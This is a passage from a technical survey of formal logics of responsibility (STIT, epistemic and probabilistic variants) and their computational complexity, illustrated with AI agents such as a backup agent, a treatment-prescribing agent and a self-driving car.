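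### Excuses from false belief

An agent may know how to prevent a harm without knowing that there is any harm to prevent. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) uses an example from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist relies on a chart that wrongly implies a patient has an empty stomach. The patient in fact ate an hour before admission, and the anaesthetic is fatal.

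In their model, a patient who is ready for surgery has value 1, withholding the anaesthetic has value 0, and death has value −1. The anaesthetist assigns a probability of 0.9 to the patient's stomach being empty, so giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, against 0 for withholding it. Objectively, she ought to have withheld it. Subjectively, she had no obligation either way, because giving it is better if the stomach is empty and withholding it is better if the stomach is full. Based on her beliefs, she ought to have given it.

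She is to blame by Naumov and Tao's definition, even with the knowledge clause, because withholding the anaesthetic would have prevented the death whether or not the patient had eaten. She did not know that she was failing to prevent a death, so Ramírez Abarca's informational responsibility does not apply. Similarly, the agent that wiped a live database after mistaking it for a test copy could have left the database alone, so any excuse it has depends on whether its evidence justified the mistake.

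### What groups know

Suppose a monitoring program detects that disk 1 works. The program cannot write backups, and the agent, which can, has no way to check the disks' condition. Whether the pair knew how to save the data depends on how group knowledge is defined. The table shows four kinds of knowledge that disk 1 works, before and after the agent reads a message from the monitor. The monitor gets no confirmation that the agent has read it.

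| Kind of knowledge | Condition | Before the message | After the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | the agent knows | no | yes |
| Shared ("everybody knows") | the agent and the monitor both know | no | yes |
| Distributed | it follows from what they know between them | yes | yes |
| Common | both know, both know that both know, and so on without end | no | no |

Naumov and Tao use distributed knowledge for coalitions. Under their definition, the pair is to blame for the loss even if neither sent a message, because the pair's combined information identifies disk 1. This is reasonable if the two could have shared what they knew, but harsh if they couldn't. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* offers a stricter test, in which each member's part of a joint strategy may depend only on what that member observes. Without a message, no such strategy saves the data in both situations.

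Sharing information turns distributed knowledge into individual knowledge. Baltag and Smets's *Learning What Others Know* models this as one agent giving others access to its database. Liu and Wang's *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) extends pooled knowledge to plans with several steps, including actions that a group can perform only together.

For the backup, it is enough that the agent knows which disk works, since only the agent has to act on that knowledge. Common knowledge is a much stronger requirement, and some groups cannot meet it. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) studies a pair in which one agent acts without seeing the state of the game, while the other sees the state but can neither act nor observe its partner's actions. The paper shows that the state can never become common knowledge between them. If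 reviewers required common knowledge before holding a group responsible, they would always excuse such a pair.

The monitor may also bear some responsibility. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) analyses the killing of a woman named Tatiana. Her parents could have protected her but did not know how, because they did not know when an attack was likely. A university did know what they could have done. The paper introduces an operator for cases in which one group knew how another could have prevented the outcome. The operator applies to a monitor that knew which disk the agent should use, so an incident review could ask why the monitor sent no warning.

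### Judging knowledge as of the decision

All these definitions refer to what the agent knew when it acted. After the loss, an engineer may find that disk 2 had failed, and the agent may read this in the log. The agent can then truthfully say that writing to disk 1 would have saved the data, but not that it knew at the time how to save the data. If it claims that it did, it is judging its decision with hindsight.

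In practice, the agent's knowledge should be evaluated as of the decision, which requires a record of what it had seen by then. A log of actions and outcomes is enough to apply the guarantee reading, but the knowledge clause also requires the messages, files and command results the agent had received, with their times, and a note of anything later removed from its working memory. The record should also list the checks that were available, because an agent that could have tested the disks knew how to save the data.

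Even a complete record shows only what information the agent had, which is not always what it knew. The disk warning might have been one line among thousands, and the agent might never have taken it into account. The logics also assume that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. If the agent at the safe had received the code in an encrypted message with only one possible solution, the agent would count as knowing the code even if finding that solution would take centuries. An agent's report should therefore distinguish what the agent had received from what it had worked out by the time it acted.

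## When actions change only the risk

An agent may have all the relevant information and still have no action that is certain to prevent harm. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prescribes treatments. Its patient has a 60% risk of dying if untreated. Treatment A reduces the risk to 55%, B to 30% and C to 10%.

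Suppose the agent prescribes A and the patient dies. On the guarantee reading, the agent could not have prevented the death, because the patient might also have died after B or C. The answer would be the same whichever treatment the agent had prescribed. The others-fixed formula is wrong in the opposite direction, as it was for the shattered bottle. A patient may survive any of the treatments, so the formula is true of the agent even if it prescribed C. Both readings therefore give the same answer for A as for C, although A was a much worse choice.

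### Three tests for responsibility for risk

The agent could not guarantee that the patient would live, but it could guarantee that the risk of death was only 10%. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore treat the risk itself as something an agent can be responsible for. In their models, chance settles the result after all the agents have acted, and Pr(φ) is the probability of φ given the actions they took. Y means "one step earlier", and [d]ψ means that ψ is true after action d whatever the other agents do. For an agent a and a bad outcome φ, they compare three tests:

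- **Threshold.** Pr(φ) > α ∧ Y∃d K_a[d](Pr(φ) ≤ α). The risk is above a fixed limit α, and the agent knew of an action that would have kept it within the limit.
- **Minimising.** ∃r (Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y∃d K_a[d](Pr(φ) < r)). The agent knew of an action that would have left a lower risk.
- **Increasing.** ∃r (Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y(Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃d K_a[d](Pr(φ) ≤ r))). The risk is higher than it was one step earlier, and the agent knew of an action that would not have raised it.

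For a group, every member must know that the joint action has this effect, and the group must be minimal.

The second example is a self-driving car on a motorway, with a 0.001% risk of an accident. The risk stays the same if the car keeps its speed, rises to 0.005% if it speeds up and falls to zero if it stops in a car park. The table shows when the agent is responsible under each test, with a threshold of 20% for the patient and 0.001% for the car.

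| Action | Risk | Guarantee reading, if the harm occurs | Threshold | Minimising | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | no | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | no | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no | no | no |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | yes | no | yes | no |
| Car speeds up | 0.005% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Car stops | 0 | no accident | no | no | no |

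The threshold test comes from *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games*, an earlier paper by the same researchers. It applies the guarantee reading to a new outcome, "the risk is above α". Its results depend heavily on the choice of α. Without being responsible, the agent could prescribe B if α were 50%, or any treatment if α were 5%, since no treatment would have met that limit. Gladyshev and colleagues add that laws against endangering others usually don't state a probability.

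The minimising test gives the right answers for the patient, but it makes the car responsible for driving normally, because the car could have stopped. The increasing test allows normal driving, but it also allows treatment A, which barely improves on no treatment. A car that was already going dangerously fast would also pass, as long as it did not accelerate.

A variant of the minimising test adds a tolerance ε by requiring Pr(φ) ≥ r + ε in its first half. With a tolerance of 0.001 percentage points, the car is responsible for speeding up but not for keeping its speed. Gladyshev and colleagues regard the logic that can express all these tests as their main contribution, and do not recommend one test for every purpose.

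### What the framework leaves out

Their models must be tree-shaped, with at most one predecessor for each state, so that the current state always determines what the agent did one step earlier. If a system can return to the same state, a modeller has to unroll it into a tree of limited depth.

Probabilities must also come from a finite list that the modeller fixes in advance. The tests compare the probability of one event in two states, which most probability logics cannot do. A finite list makes this possible by replacing "there is a value r" with a long "or" over the listed values. This suits risks that people already sort into categories, such as the "fewer than 1 in 1000" on medicine leaflets. But the choice of list can change the answer. If the list contains only the percentages in the patient example, plus 0 and 100%, the test with a small tolerance no longer makes the agent responsible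 for prescribing B, because the formula needs a listed value that is above C's 10% and below B's 30% by at least the tolerance. Adding 20% to the list restores the expected answer.

The third limit is that a formula cannot express "at some earlier point" without a fixed number of steps. Each Y goes back one step, so a formula can cover two steps or ten, but an investigator who does not know how far back the avoidable mistake was has to set a maximum first.

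The starting risk is also ambiguous. In the formal model of the patient, the 60% is the probability that the previous step would already have left the patient dead, but in the informal story it is the risk of leaving the patient untreated. Anyone using the increasing test has to decide which baseline they mean.

### Probability and the two readings

The three tests assign probabilities to chance events but not to other agents' choices. Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* gives every history a weight, so those choices have probabilities too. Its guiding principle is that an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had an action that would have made the outcome less likely. Like the two original readings, Streit's definitions require that the outcome happened.

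The principle has two versions. In the first, the probability depends only on the agent's own action. With [a]_k φ for "given a's action, φ has probability k", the condition is

φ ∧ [a]_k φ ∧ ◇[a]_c φ, where c < k

The second version requires that the agent could have lowered the probability of the outcome, with the others' actual actions held fixed. It corresponds to computer scientist Marek Sergot's stricter form of the others-fixed reading, which requires that another action by the agent, together with the others' actual actions, would have *guaranteed* that the outcome did not happen. This repairs the fault in the original formula.

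Streit tests the definitions on two cases. In the first, Alice carries a vase outside, and chance rain ruins it. Bob could have carried it out but does not. In the second, Alice and Bob must both shoot at someone, but each can load either a blank or a bullet. One bullet may kill and two certainly will. Alice and Bob both load bullets, and the victim dies. The table also includes two river cases in which each factory has 20 kg of pollutant. The table assumes that each person or factory acts independently and might have acted differently.

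| Case | Guarantee reading | Others-fixed reading, Sergot's form | Lower probability, others left open | Lower probability, others held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and the vase | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alice and the bullet | no | no | yes | yes |
| Factory A, both dump | no | no | yes | no |
| Factory A, only A dumps | no | yes | yes | yes |

Sergot used the vase case to argue for his form over the guarantee reading. Streit replies that the first probabilistic version, the natural extension of the guarantee reading, also makes Alice responsible. If Bob takes the vase out half the time and it rains half the time, the vase has a 50% chance of ruin when Alice takes it out and a 25% chance when she does not. Streit says this works for any weights, but it requires that neither the rain nor Bob's choice depends on what Alice does.

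The shooting is a counterexample to both older readings. Alice could not have guaranteed the victim's survival by loading a blank, even given what Bob did, because his bullet might have killed the victim anyway. Under both probabilistic versions, she is responsible because her bullet raised the chance of death.

Streit proves that each older reading is the limiting case of a probabilistic version, where the alternative reduces the probability of the outcome to zero. A counterexample where the alternative only lowers this probability therefore shows only that the older reading is too crude, not whether to hold the others' actions fixed. Streit thinks that choice depends on the situation. Holding them fixed makes sense if the agent knew what the others would do, and leaving them open makes more sense if it didn't.

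For an agent judging itself, the version that leaves the other agents' actions open has clear advantages over the guarantee reading. The lone polluter no longer escapes responsibility, because dumping made the fish's death more likely. A modeller also can't excuse the maintenance agent by adding an administrator who might have wiped everything, because a backup would still have lowered the risk. This version also avoids the hindsight problem in rock-paper-scissors, because no choice lowers the chance of losing to an opponent who is equally likely to show each sign.

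These advantages depend on reasonable probabilities for what other people and programs will do, and an incident log may not supply them. The principle is also as strict as the minimising test, because any reduction in probability counts, however small. A car that kept its speed and then had an accident would still be responsible.

### Degrees of responsibility

A graded measure can distinguish the car from the agent that prescribed A without a threshold. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* defines the blameworthiness of an action a for φ, relative to an alternative a′, as

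max(0, Pr(φ after a) − Pr(φ after a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is zero if a′ costs no more than a. N is larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all alternatives.

If the treatments cost the same, the degree is 0.45 for A, 0.20 for B and zero for C. The degree for keeping the car's speed is at most 0.00001. If C costs 50 units more than the other treatments and N is 100, the degree falls to 0.10 for B and 0.25 for A. A's degree now comes from the comparison with B, which would have cut the risk by 25 points at no extra cost. C would have cut it by 45 points, but its extra cost halves that to 22.5.

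Cost gives a better reason than a tolerance does for accepting normal driving. Stopping would reduce the risk slightly but defeat the purpose of the journey. However, someone has to decide what counts as a cost and how much it matters, and a developer could make an agent look blameless by setting N only just above the cost of being careful.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) compares several measures, including one for risk taking and one for negligence. The negligence measure subtracts the risk that no available action could have avoided, so an agent that took the least risky action scores zero. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) applies a similar idea to decisions with several steps. At each step, it measures how far a group's action raised the lowest risk that the group could still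 achieve. Suppose the prescribing agent waits a week, C becomes unavailable, and the agent then prescribes B. Under the minimising test, the agent is not at fault at the last step, because B was the safest treatment left. But waiting raised the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 30%, and this measure includes that increase of 20 percentage points.

A different way of measuring the degree of responsibility can give perverse results. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) takes the probability of the courses of events in which the agent acts differently, the others act the same, and the outcome is avoided. It divides this by the probability of all the courses of events that avoid the outcome.

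Suppose the operator runs the migration half the time, and the maintenance agent takes a backup with probability b. On h3, the agent could have avoided the loss only through h1, which has probability b/2. The three histories without a loss together have probability (1 + b)/2, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the agent's degree of responsibility, b/(1 + b). An agent that takes backups 90% of the time scores about 0.47 when it skips one, while an agent that takes them 10% of the time scores about 0.09. The measure therefore assigns less responsibility to the habitually careless agent for the same omission. Such a measure is a poor basis for self-assessment, though it may describe how a system usually behaves.

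All these measures assess one agent or group at a time. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides responsibility among agents using Shapley shares, a game-theory method for splitting a joint result.

### Doing one's best without probabilities

Often nobody knows the probabilities, but an agent can still compare its actions case by case, as in the secret vote on whether to spare the cat. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment it cannot predict.

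One strategy dominates another if, however the environment behaves, it avoids the bad outcome whenever the other does. A strategy is best-effort if no strategy that dominates it also succeeds in a case where the original fails. An agent is *inexcusably* responsible for an outcome that happened if it had a strategy that dominates the one it used and would have avoided the outcome, given how the environment behaved.

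In their example, a robot looks after a plant for a day, and the plant should get water exactly once, from either the robot or the rain. The robot waters it in the morning, and rain falls in the evening. Given the rain, the robot could have avoided overwatering by doing nothing, but that would have failed on a dry day. Neither strategy dominates the other, so the robot has an excuse. It would have no excuse for watering the plant twice, because that could never have met the goal.

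At least one best-effort strategy always exists, and De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent following one can never become inexcusably responsible, even if it cannot avoid the harm. Applying the definition after an incident is harder, because a log shows how the environment responded to what the agent did, but not how it would have responded to anything else. When only the log is available, De Giacomo and colleagues count the agent as responsible if at least one pattern of behaviour consistent with the log would make it so. An agent can therefore count as responsible even when the log doesn't establish that the alternative would have worked.

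The patient example shows the problem with ignoring probabilities in this approach. If even one possible patient would survive A but die after C, perhaps because of a rare allergy, C does not dominate A. If B does not dominate A either, prescribing A counts as best effort despite the 55% risk. Best-effort responsibility is useful when the agent has no reliable estimates, but an agent that knows the percentages should have to use them.

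### Whether the harm has to occur

When the car speeds up, it takes the same risk whether or not an accident follows, but the guarantee reading makes the car responsible only if one does. Gladyshev and colleagues regard this as a fault, and point to offences such as reckless driving and leaving a gun where a child can reach it. In Naumov and Tao's shooting case, the grandfather left his gun exposed, and the risk he took was the same whether or not the girl died.

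Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, compares two drivers who each drink ten beers and drive home carefully. After a kilometre, the police stop one driver, who gets a €300 fine. At the same point, the other kills someone crossing the road and is convicted of involuntary manslaughter. Up to then, the two had done exactly the same thing. Broersen argues that if people are morally responsible only for what they control, the drivers are equally responsible, and only their legal treatment differs.

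However, people tend to judge the second driver more harshly, and Broersen accepts that the law cannot move too far from what people find morally justified. He also credits the philosopher Thomas Nagel with the point that denying luck in outcomes only moves the problem elsewhere, since luck also affects people's characters and intentions. Still, the argument is convincing about the choice itself, because whether a pedestrian crosses the road a moment later cannot change how risky it was to drive.

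Even when responsibility does not require harm to occur, it can still depend partly on luck. On h4, the maintenance agent skips the backup and the operator happens to delay the migration. The tests of Gladyshev and colleagues measure risk given everyone's actions, so the risk of data loss on h4 is zero and the agent is not responsible for any risk. On h3, where the agent also skips the backup, the risk is 100%.

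An earlier logic avoids this by using the agent's own expectations. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen, 2011) adds a logical operator for choices that the agent believes have at least a given chance of producing an outcome. If the maintenance agent thought the human operator was 90% likely to run the migration, then by its own estimate, skipping the backup carried a 90% risk of loss on both h3 and h4.

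Broersen also defines an attempt as a choice that gives the highest available chance of success, even if that chance is low. Buying a lottery ticket can be an attempt to win the jackpot. In the two-disk case, an agent that thinks both disks are equally likely to work attempts to save the data if it writes to either one, but not if it skips the backup. This definition distinguishes a wrong guess from no attempt, which the knowledge clause alone does not do. However, an overconfident agent could excuse itself by underestimating the risk, so a reviewer also has to ask whether its estimate was reasonable given the evidence it had.

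An agent should be able to answer both "Could I have prevented it?", which only makes sense after something has happened, and "Did I take a risk I could have avoided?", which also applies to near misses. Reviewers should not wait for harm before asking the second question. If the agent prescribes B to 100 patients like the one in the example, about 30 will die, compared with about 10 if it prescribes C. A review that looks only at deaths would examine about 30 of the 100 identical bad decisions. If the agent had prescribed C, the same review would examine about 10 decisions, even though no available choice was safer.

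## What it costs to compute the answer

Anyone can apply these definitions to the backup case by checking four histories. A real deployment may involve dozens of people and programs, and each one multiplies the number of histories. Whether a machine can still compute the judgment depends on the task and the description of the case.

Satisfiability, which means deciding whether any model makes a formula true, is usually the hardest task. A developer could use it to test whether a set of rules about responsibility contradicts itself, or whether one statement in an incident report follows from the rest. Model checking is easier because the model is part of the input, and the computer only has to decide whether the formula is true at a given moment and history.

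Most real incidents fall in between. The investigator has a log of what everyone did and a short rule, such as "the data are lost if and only if the agent skips the backup and the operator runs the migration", but nobody has written out all the histories.

### Whether any model makes a formula true

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

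Balbiani and colleagues studied individual STIT logic, which has operators for single agents but none for time. They proved that satisfiability is NP-complete with one agent and NEXPTIME-complete with two or more. In NEXPTIME, unlike in NP, the certificate and the time needed to check it may grow exponentially with the size of the input. No algorithm solves a NEXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time on every input.

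The certificate in this case is a model. According to *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), a satisfiable formula of length m is true in some model where each agent has at most 2^m actions, because 2^m histories are enough. For a formula of 20 symbols, that is up to about a million histories. Adding a second agent can make the model much larger because the model becomes a grid, with one agent's actions as rows and the other's as columns, and a short formula can require a very large grid.

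Statements about groups are even harder. Group STIT can express that any given set of agents together sees to it that something is true. Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of this logic is satisfiable when there are three or more agents. Their proof starts from S5ⁿ, a logic of points in an n-dimensional grid, where □ᵢφ is true at a point if φ is true at every point that differs from it at most in coordinate i.

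If each coordinate records one agent's action, moving along coordinate i means that agent i acts differently while everyone else's action stays the same. So □ᵢφ becomes [−i]φ, "everyone except i sees to it that φ". A point in the grid is a single possibility, but an action profile may leave several histories open, so the translation adds a clause that gives each basic statement the same truth value in every history of a profile. An algorithm for group STIT would then also decide S5ⁿ, which earlier work had proved undecidable for n ≥ 3.

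Other papers word this bound differently. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, write "more than two agents", which agrees with the theorem. Schwarzentruber and Semmling, in *STIT is dangerously undecidable* (2014), write "greater than three", which would leave the case of exactly three agents open, but the theorem they cite covers it. They also point to a formula with four basic statements that is true only in infinite models, so a program that searched every finite model would never find one for it.

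The undecidability comes from the operator [−i], which appears in the others-fixed reading, φ ∧ ¬[−i]φ. If each action profile leaves only one history open, [−i]φ means the same as "φ is true and i could not have prevented it" on that reading. A language whose only special operator is "could have prevented", read this way, is therefore already undecidable with three agents. The guarantee reading, φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ, needs only necessity and operators for single agents, so satisfiability is decidable for any number of agents.

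Reasoning about groups is easier in coalition logic, which describes only what they *can* do. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that satisfiability for coalition logic is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Group STIT is harder because it also describes what groups actually do.

Adding time to the logic can make satisfiability harder to decide. Boudou and Lorini use concurrent game structures, which are graphs of states where the agents' joint actions determine which states can come next. With operators for "next" and "until", satisfiability for individual STIT is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. This is no harder than for CTL*, the branching-time logic they extended with agents. With "next" alone, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, as it is without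 time.

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds obligations and an operator for the group of all agents, and the logic remains decidable. Undecidability comes from groups of intermediate size. Boudou and Lorini note that group STIT with time is undecidable for three or more agents, even if no group has more than two members.

### One judgment at a time

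An incident report needs only part of the language. Schwarzentruber and Semmling examine fragments built in three layers. The first layer consists of plain statements of fact, such as "the data are lost". The second consists of "see-to-it" formulas, which apply [J] to a plain statement for some group J. The third consists of "can" formulas, which put ◇ in front of a see-to-it formula.

The fragments differ in where they allow "not". Outer negation applies to complete statements, including "can" formulas, while inner negation applies to see-to-it formulas, including those that follow ◇.

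| Fragment | Outer negation | Inner negation | Fixed number of agents | Unlimited number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dfSTIT | yes | no | NP-complete | NP-hard and co-NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| dfSTIT2 | no | yes | NP-complete | NP-hard and co-NP-hard, in Σ3 |
| boolSTIT | yes | yes | undecidable with more than three agents | undecidable |

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Σ3 contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z that passes a given polynomial-time test?" Schwarzentruber and Semmling's wording puts the number of agents one too high for the full language, so it is unclear whether boolSTIT is also undecidable with exactly three agents.

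Under either reading, a single judgment belongs to both NP-complete fragments. The next table shows this, where [all] means the group of all agents, and adds some statements that a fuller report might contain.

| Statement | Formula | Fragment |
|---|---|---|
| i could have prevented p, guarantee reading | p ∧ ◇[i]¬p | dfSTIT and dfSTIT2 |
| i could have prevented p, others-fixed reading | p ∧ ¬[−i]p | dfSTIT and dfSTIT2 |
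| Nobody could have prevented p, guarantee reading | p ∧ ¬◇[1]¬p ∧ … ∧ ¬◇[n]¬p | dfSTIT |
| p could have happened in a way that i could have prevented, others-fixed reading | ◇([all]p ∧ ¬[−i]p) | dfSTIT2 |
| The last two statements together | both formulas joined by ∧ | boolSTIT |

The combination in the last row is plausible. Both statements are true when the two factories that each have 20 kg of pollutant dump it, since A might have been the only one to dump. A report that included both facts would fall in the undecidable fragment. No program can check every report of this kind, though it may still be possible to check this particular one.

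The way a judgment is written also affects whether it falls within one of the fragments. Naumov and Tao's definition of counterfactual responsibility through refraining, φ ∧ ST_i ¬ST_i ¬φ, puts one see-to-it formula inside another, which none of the fragments allow. The equivalent formula φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ is in both NP-complete fragments. Statements about knowledge or time fall outside all three.

These results assume that an action profile leaves exactly one history open. To cover chance, Schwarzentruber and Semmling add an extra agent whose actions settle whatever the others leave open. As printed, their translation includes this agent in every group, which must be a slip, because it would then be contradictory to say that p happened although all the original agents together did not ensure it. Leaving the extra agent out of every group avoids the problem.

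### Checking a complete model

Given a list of all the histories, a program can quickly check the guarantee reading at a single moment. It goes through the list once and crosses out each of the agent's actions that appears in a history with the bad outcome. If the outcome happened and any action is left, the agent could have prevented it. For the others-fixed reading, with one history per profile, the program looks only at histories where the others act as they actually did and checks whether the outcome is absent from any of them.

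Trees with several steps are not much harder if each agent knows all earlier moves. Jiang and Naumov describe Shi's result that a program can check any formula about counterfactual responsibility, including formulas about responsibility gaps and higher-order responsibility, in time polynomial in the number of endings.

Gladyshev and colleagues report that their logic of risk has an efficient model-checking procedure and decidable satisfiability. But the formulas can be long, because "there is an action d" is short for a list of alternatives joined by "or", with one entry for each joint action. For a group of ten agents with three actions each, the list has 59,049 entries.

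Checking whether a group is minimal can also take a lot of computation, since a group of 20 contains more than a million smaller groups. On the guarantee reading without knowledge, adding members never removes a group's ability to prevent something, so a program only needs to check, for each member, whether the others could still have prevented the outcome. This shortcut fails under the definition of Gladyshev and colleagues, which requires every member to know that the joint action works. Adding a member who lacks that knowledge can make a group stop meeting the definition, so a small group may meet it when every slightly larger one does not.

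Limited knowledge causes a more serious difficulty when agents act several times. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines responsibility on concurrent game structures in terms of agents' strategies and knowledge. For a single decision, a program only has to test each action in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, but with several decisions, working backwards from the endings can give the wrong answer.

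In the two-disk case, for example, a program that works backwards would mark both situations as safe because each contains an action that saves the data, even though no single action works in both. The program has to check complete uniform strategies instead, and an agent with two options in each of 20 situations it can tell apart has about a million of them.

Deciding whether a suitable uniform strategy exists on an explicit finite tree is in NP, because a program can quickly check a proposed strategy. If the process has no time limit, the problem is undecidable in general for groups whose members must each rely on their own memory of what they have seen.

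### Starting from a short description

Complete models quickly become too large to write down. If 30 agents each make one yes-or-no decision, there are 2³⁰ action profiles, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that checks a million profiles per second would need about 18 minutes. With 60 agents, it would need more than 36,000 years. A method that is polynomial in the number of endings is therefore exponential in the number of agents, even if the rule that determines the outcome fits on one line, such as "the data are lost if and only if nobody makes a copy".

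Standard STIT models with time are infinite, so checking them directly is not feasible. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-It-That'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) describes a case by stating which facts each agent controls and which it attempts to change. This makes model checking feasible in practice, although it is PSPACE-complete.

*DL-PA and DCL-PC* (Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) proves that model checking and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete for two related logics, in which agents control yes-or-no variables or assign values to them. The paper also reports that earlier proofs of the PSPACE bound were inadequate.

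Describing models compactly can make model checking as hard as satisfiability. Boudou and Lorini give the example of ATL, a logic of what groups can achieve over time. Satisfiability for ATL is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it requires exponential time in the worst case. Model checking takes polynomial time when the game structures are explicit, but it is also EXPTIME-complete when the models are described in a compact language.

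Jiang and Naumov work out what this means for responsibility when agents 1 to n act once each, in order, and know all earlier actions. Yes-or-no variables v_i encode agent i's action, and a formula γ states the condition for avoiding harm. Agent i could have prevented the harm exactly when

¬γ ∧ ∃v_i ∀v_{i+1} … ∀v_n γ

is true. The first part means that the harm happened. The second means that agent i had an action for which γ would have been true whatever the later agents did. The earlier agents' variables keep their actual values.

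For three factories with 20 kg each, where a, b and c mean that A, B and C dump, the formula for B is

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ ∃b ∀c ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c)

The b and c after the quantifiers range over possible actions, regardless of what B and C actually did. If A dumped, a is true and the second part is false, so B could not have prevented the death. If A held back, choosing "no" for b does not make the second part true either, because C might still dump.

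The judgment has the form "there is an action of mine such that, for all later actions", which places it in the class Σ2, where one "there is" is followed by one "for all". A construction from Jiang and Naumov's proofs shows that the judgment can be as hard as any problem in that class. The construction takes any statement φ about the variables of two agents, gives the first agent an extra switch, and counts it as harm unless φ is true and the switch is on. In a history where the switch is off, the harm has happened, and the first agent could have prevented it exactly when some setting of its own variables makes φ true whatever the second agent does.

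The problem is this hard only when the agent has a very large number of possible actions. The maintenance agent has two, so a program can check, for each one, whether any combination of the later agents' actions would still lead to harm. Each check is an ordinary satisfiability (SAT) problem without modal operators, for which highly developed solvers exist. If at least one action leaves no combination that leads to harm, the agent could have prevented the harm.

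The others-fixed reading needs even less computation when nothing is random. The program takes the others' actions from the log and evaluates γ once for each action available to the agent. This reading is therefore the easier one to apply to a recorded incident, even though it makes general reasoning undecidable.

### The cost of checking a whole process

Designers have a harder task than investigators because they must consider every possible ending. The classes below continue the pattern of Σ2 and Σ3. A Π class starts with "for all" instead of "there is", and the number in each class's name is the number of alternating blocks.

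| Property of the process | Complexity |
|---|---|
| At most one agent is responsible for any harm (no diffusion) | Π2-complete |
| At least one agent is responsible for any harm (no gap) | Π3-complete |
| Exactly one agent is responsible for any harm | Π2-complete |
| Some agent is responsible at order d or lower for any harm | Π(2d+1)-complete |

Ruling out gaps takes three blocks of quantifiers: for all action profiles that lead to harm, there is an agent with an action that, for all later actions, would have avoided the harm. Ruling out diffusion takes two. The condition is that no two agents were responsible, and negating "there is … for all" gives "for all … there is". The initial "for all profiles" then merges with the "for all" that follows it.

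Surprisingly, ruling out both gaps and diffusion is no harder than ruling out diffusion alone. The first agent along a path who can guarantee no harm is responsible if harm follows, so no later agent may be. This agent's own action must therefore always settle the result, because otherwise some later agent could prevent harm on some path. Once the result is settled, "no harm whatever the later agents do" means the same as "no harm for at least one combination of later actions". The formula can therefore use "there is" instead of "for all", which removes one block.

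Each higher order of responsibility adds two quantifier blocks, because it requires another check of whether an agent had an action that would have avoided the gap at the order below, whatever the later agents did. To prove that no shorter formula is enough in general, Jiang and Naumov use a game with 2d + 1 agents. Devil controls the odd-numbered agents, and so moves first and last, and tries to cause harm. Moralist controls the even-numbered agents and tries to avoid it. For the processes in the proof, Moralist has a winning strategy exactly when every harmful ending has somebody responsible for it at order d or lower. Describing a winning strategy takes one quantifier block per agent.

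For a given process with n agents, the computation needed does not rise without limit as d increases. If harm was avoidable at all, the n-th-order gap is empty, so once d reaches n, the only remaining question is whether any action profile avoids harm, which is a problem in NP.

In many practical cases, a designer can choose a process whose structure makes responsibility easy to prove, such as a right-of-way rule or a fixed point at which one named person can stop a launch. Jiang and Naumov conclude that nobody can design accountable processes by brute force or by picking one and checking that it works. That is too pessimistic for these cases, because their result is about arbitrary rules.

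### Provers and model checkers

Software for STIT logic has developed slowly. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, trace the first steps to 2005, when Arkoudas and colleagues encoded Horty's logic of obligation in the proof system Athena. Their program could verify a proof but had no search procedure guaranteed to stop. Wansing's 2006 proof system had the same limitation. Lyon and van Berkel argue that a later system by Negri and Pavlović can also fail to stop on some formulas because it does not check for loops.

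Their own algorithm does check for loops, and it always ends with either a proof or a countermodel, a model where the formula is false. It covers single moments and individual agents, with or without obligations. Suppose an incident report argues that the maintenance agent could have prevented the loss because the operator could have, or in symbols, (p ∧ ◇[o]¬p) → ◇[a]¬p. One countermodel is a night when the only backup disk is dead. The agent can't save the data by running a backup, but the operator can still save it by delaying the migration. A reviewer can inspect this countermodel to see what the argument overlooked.

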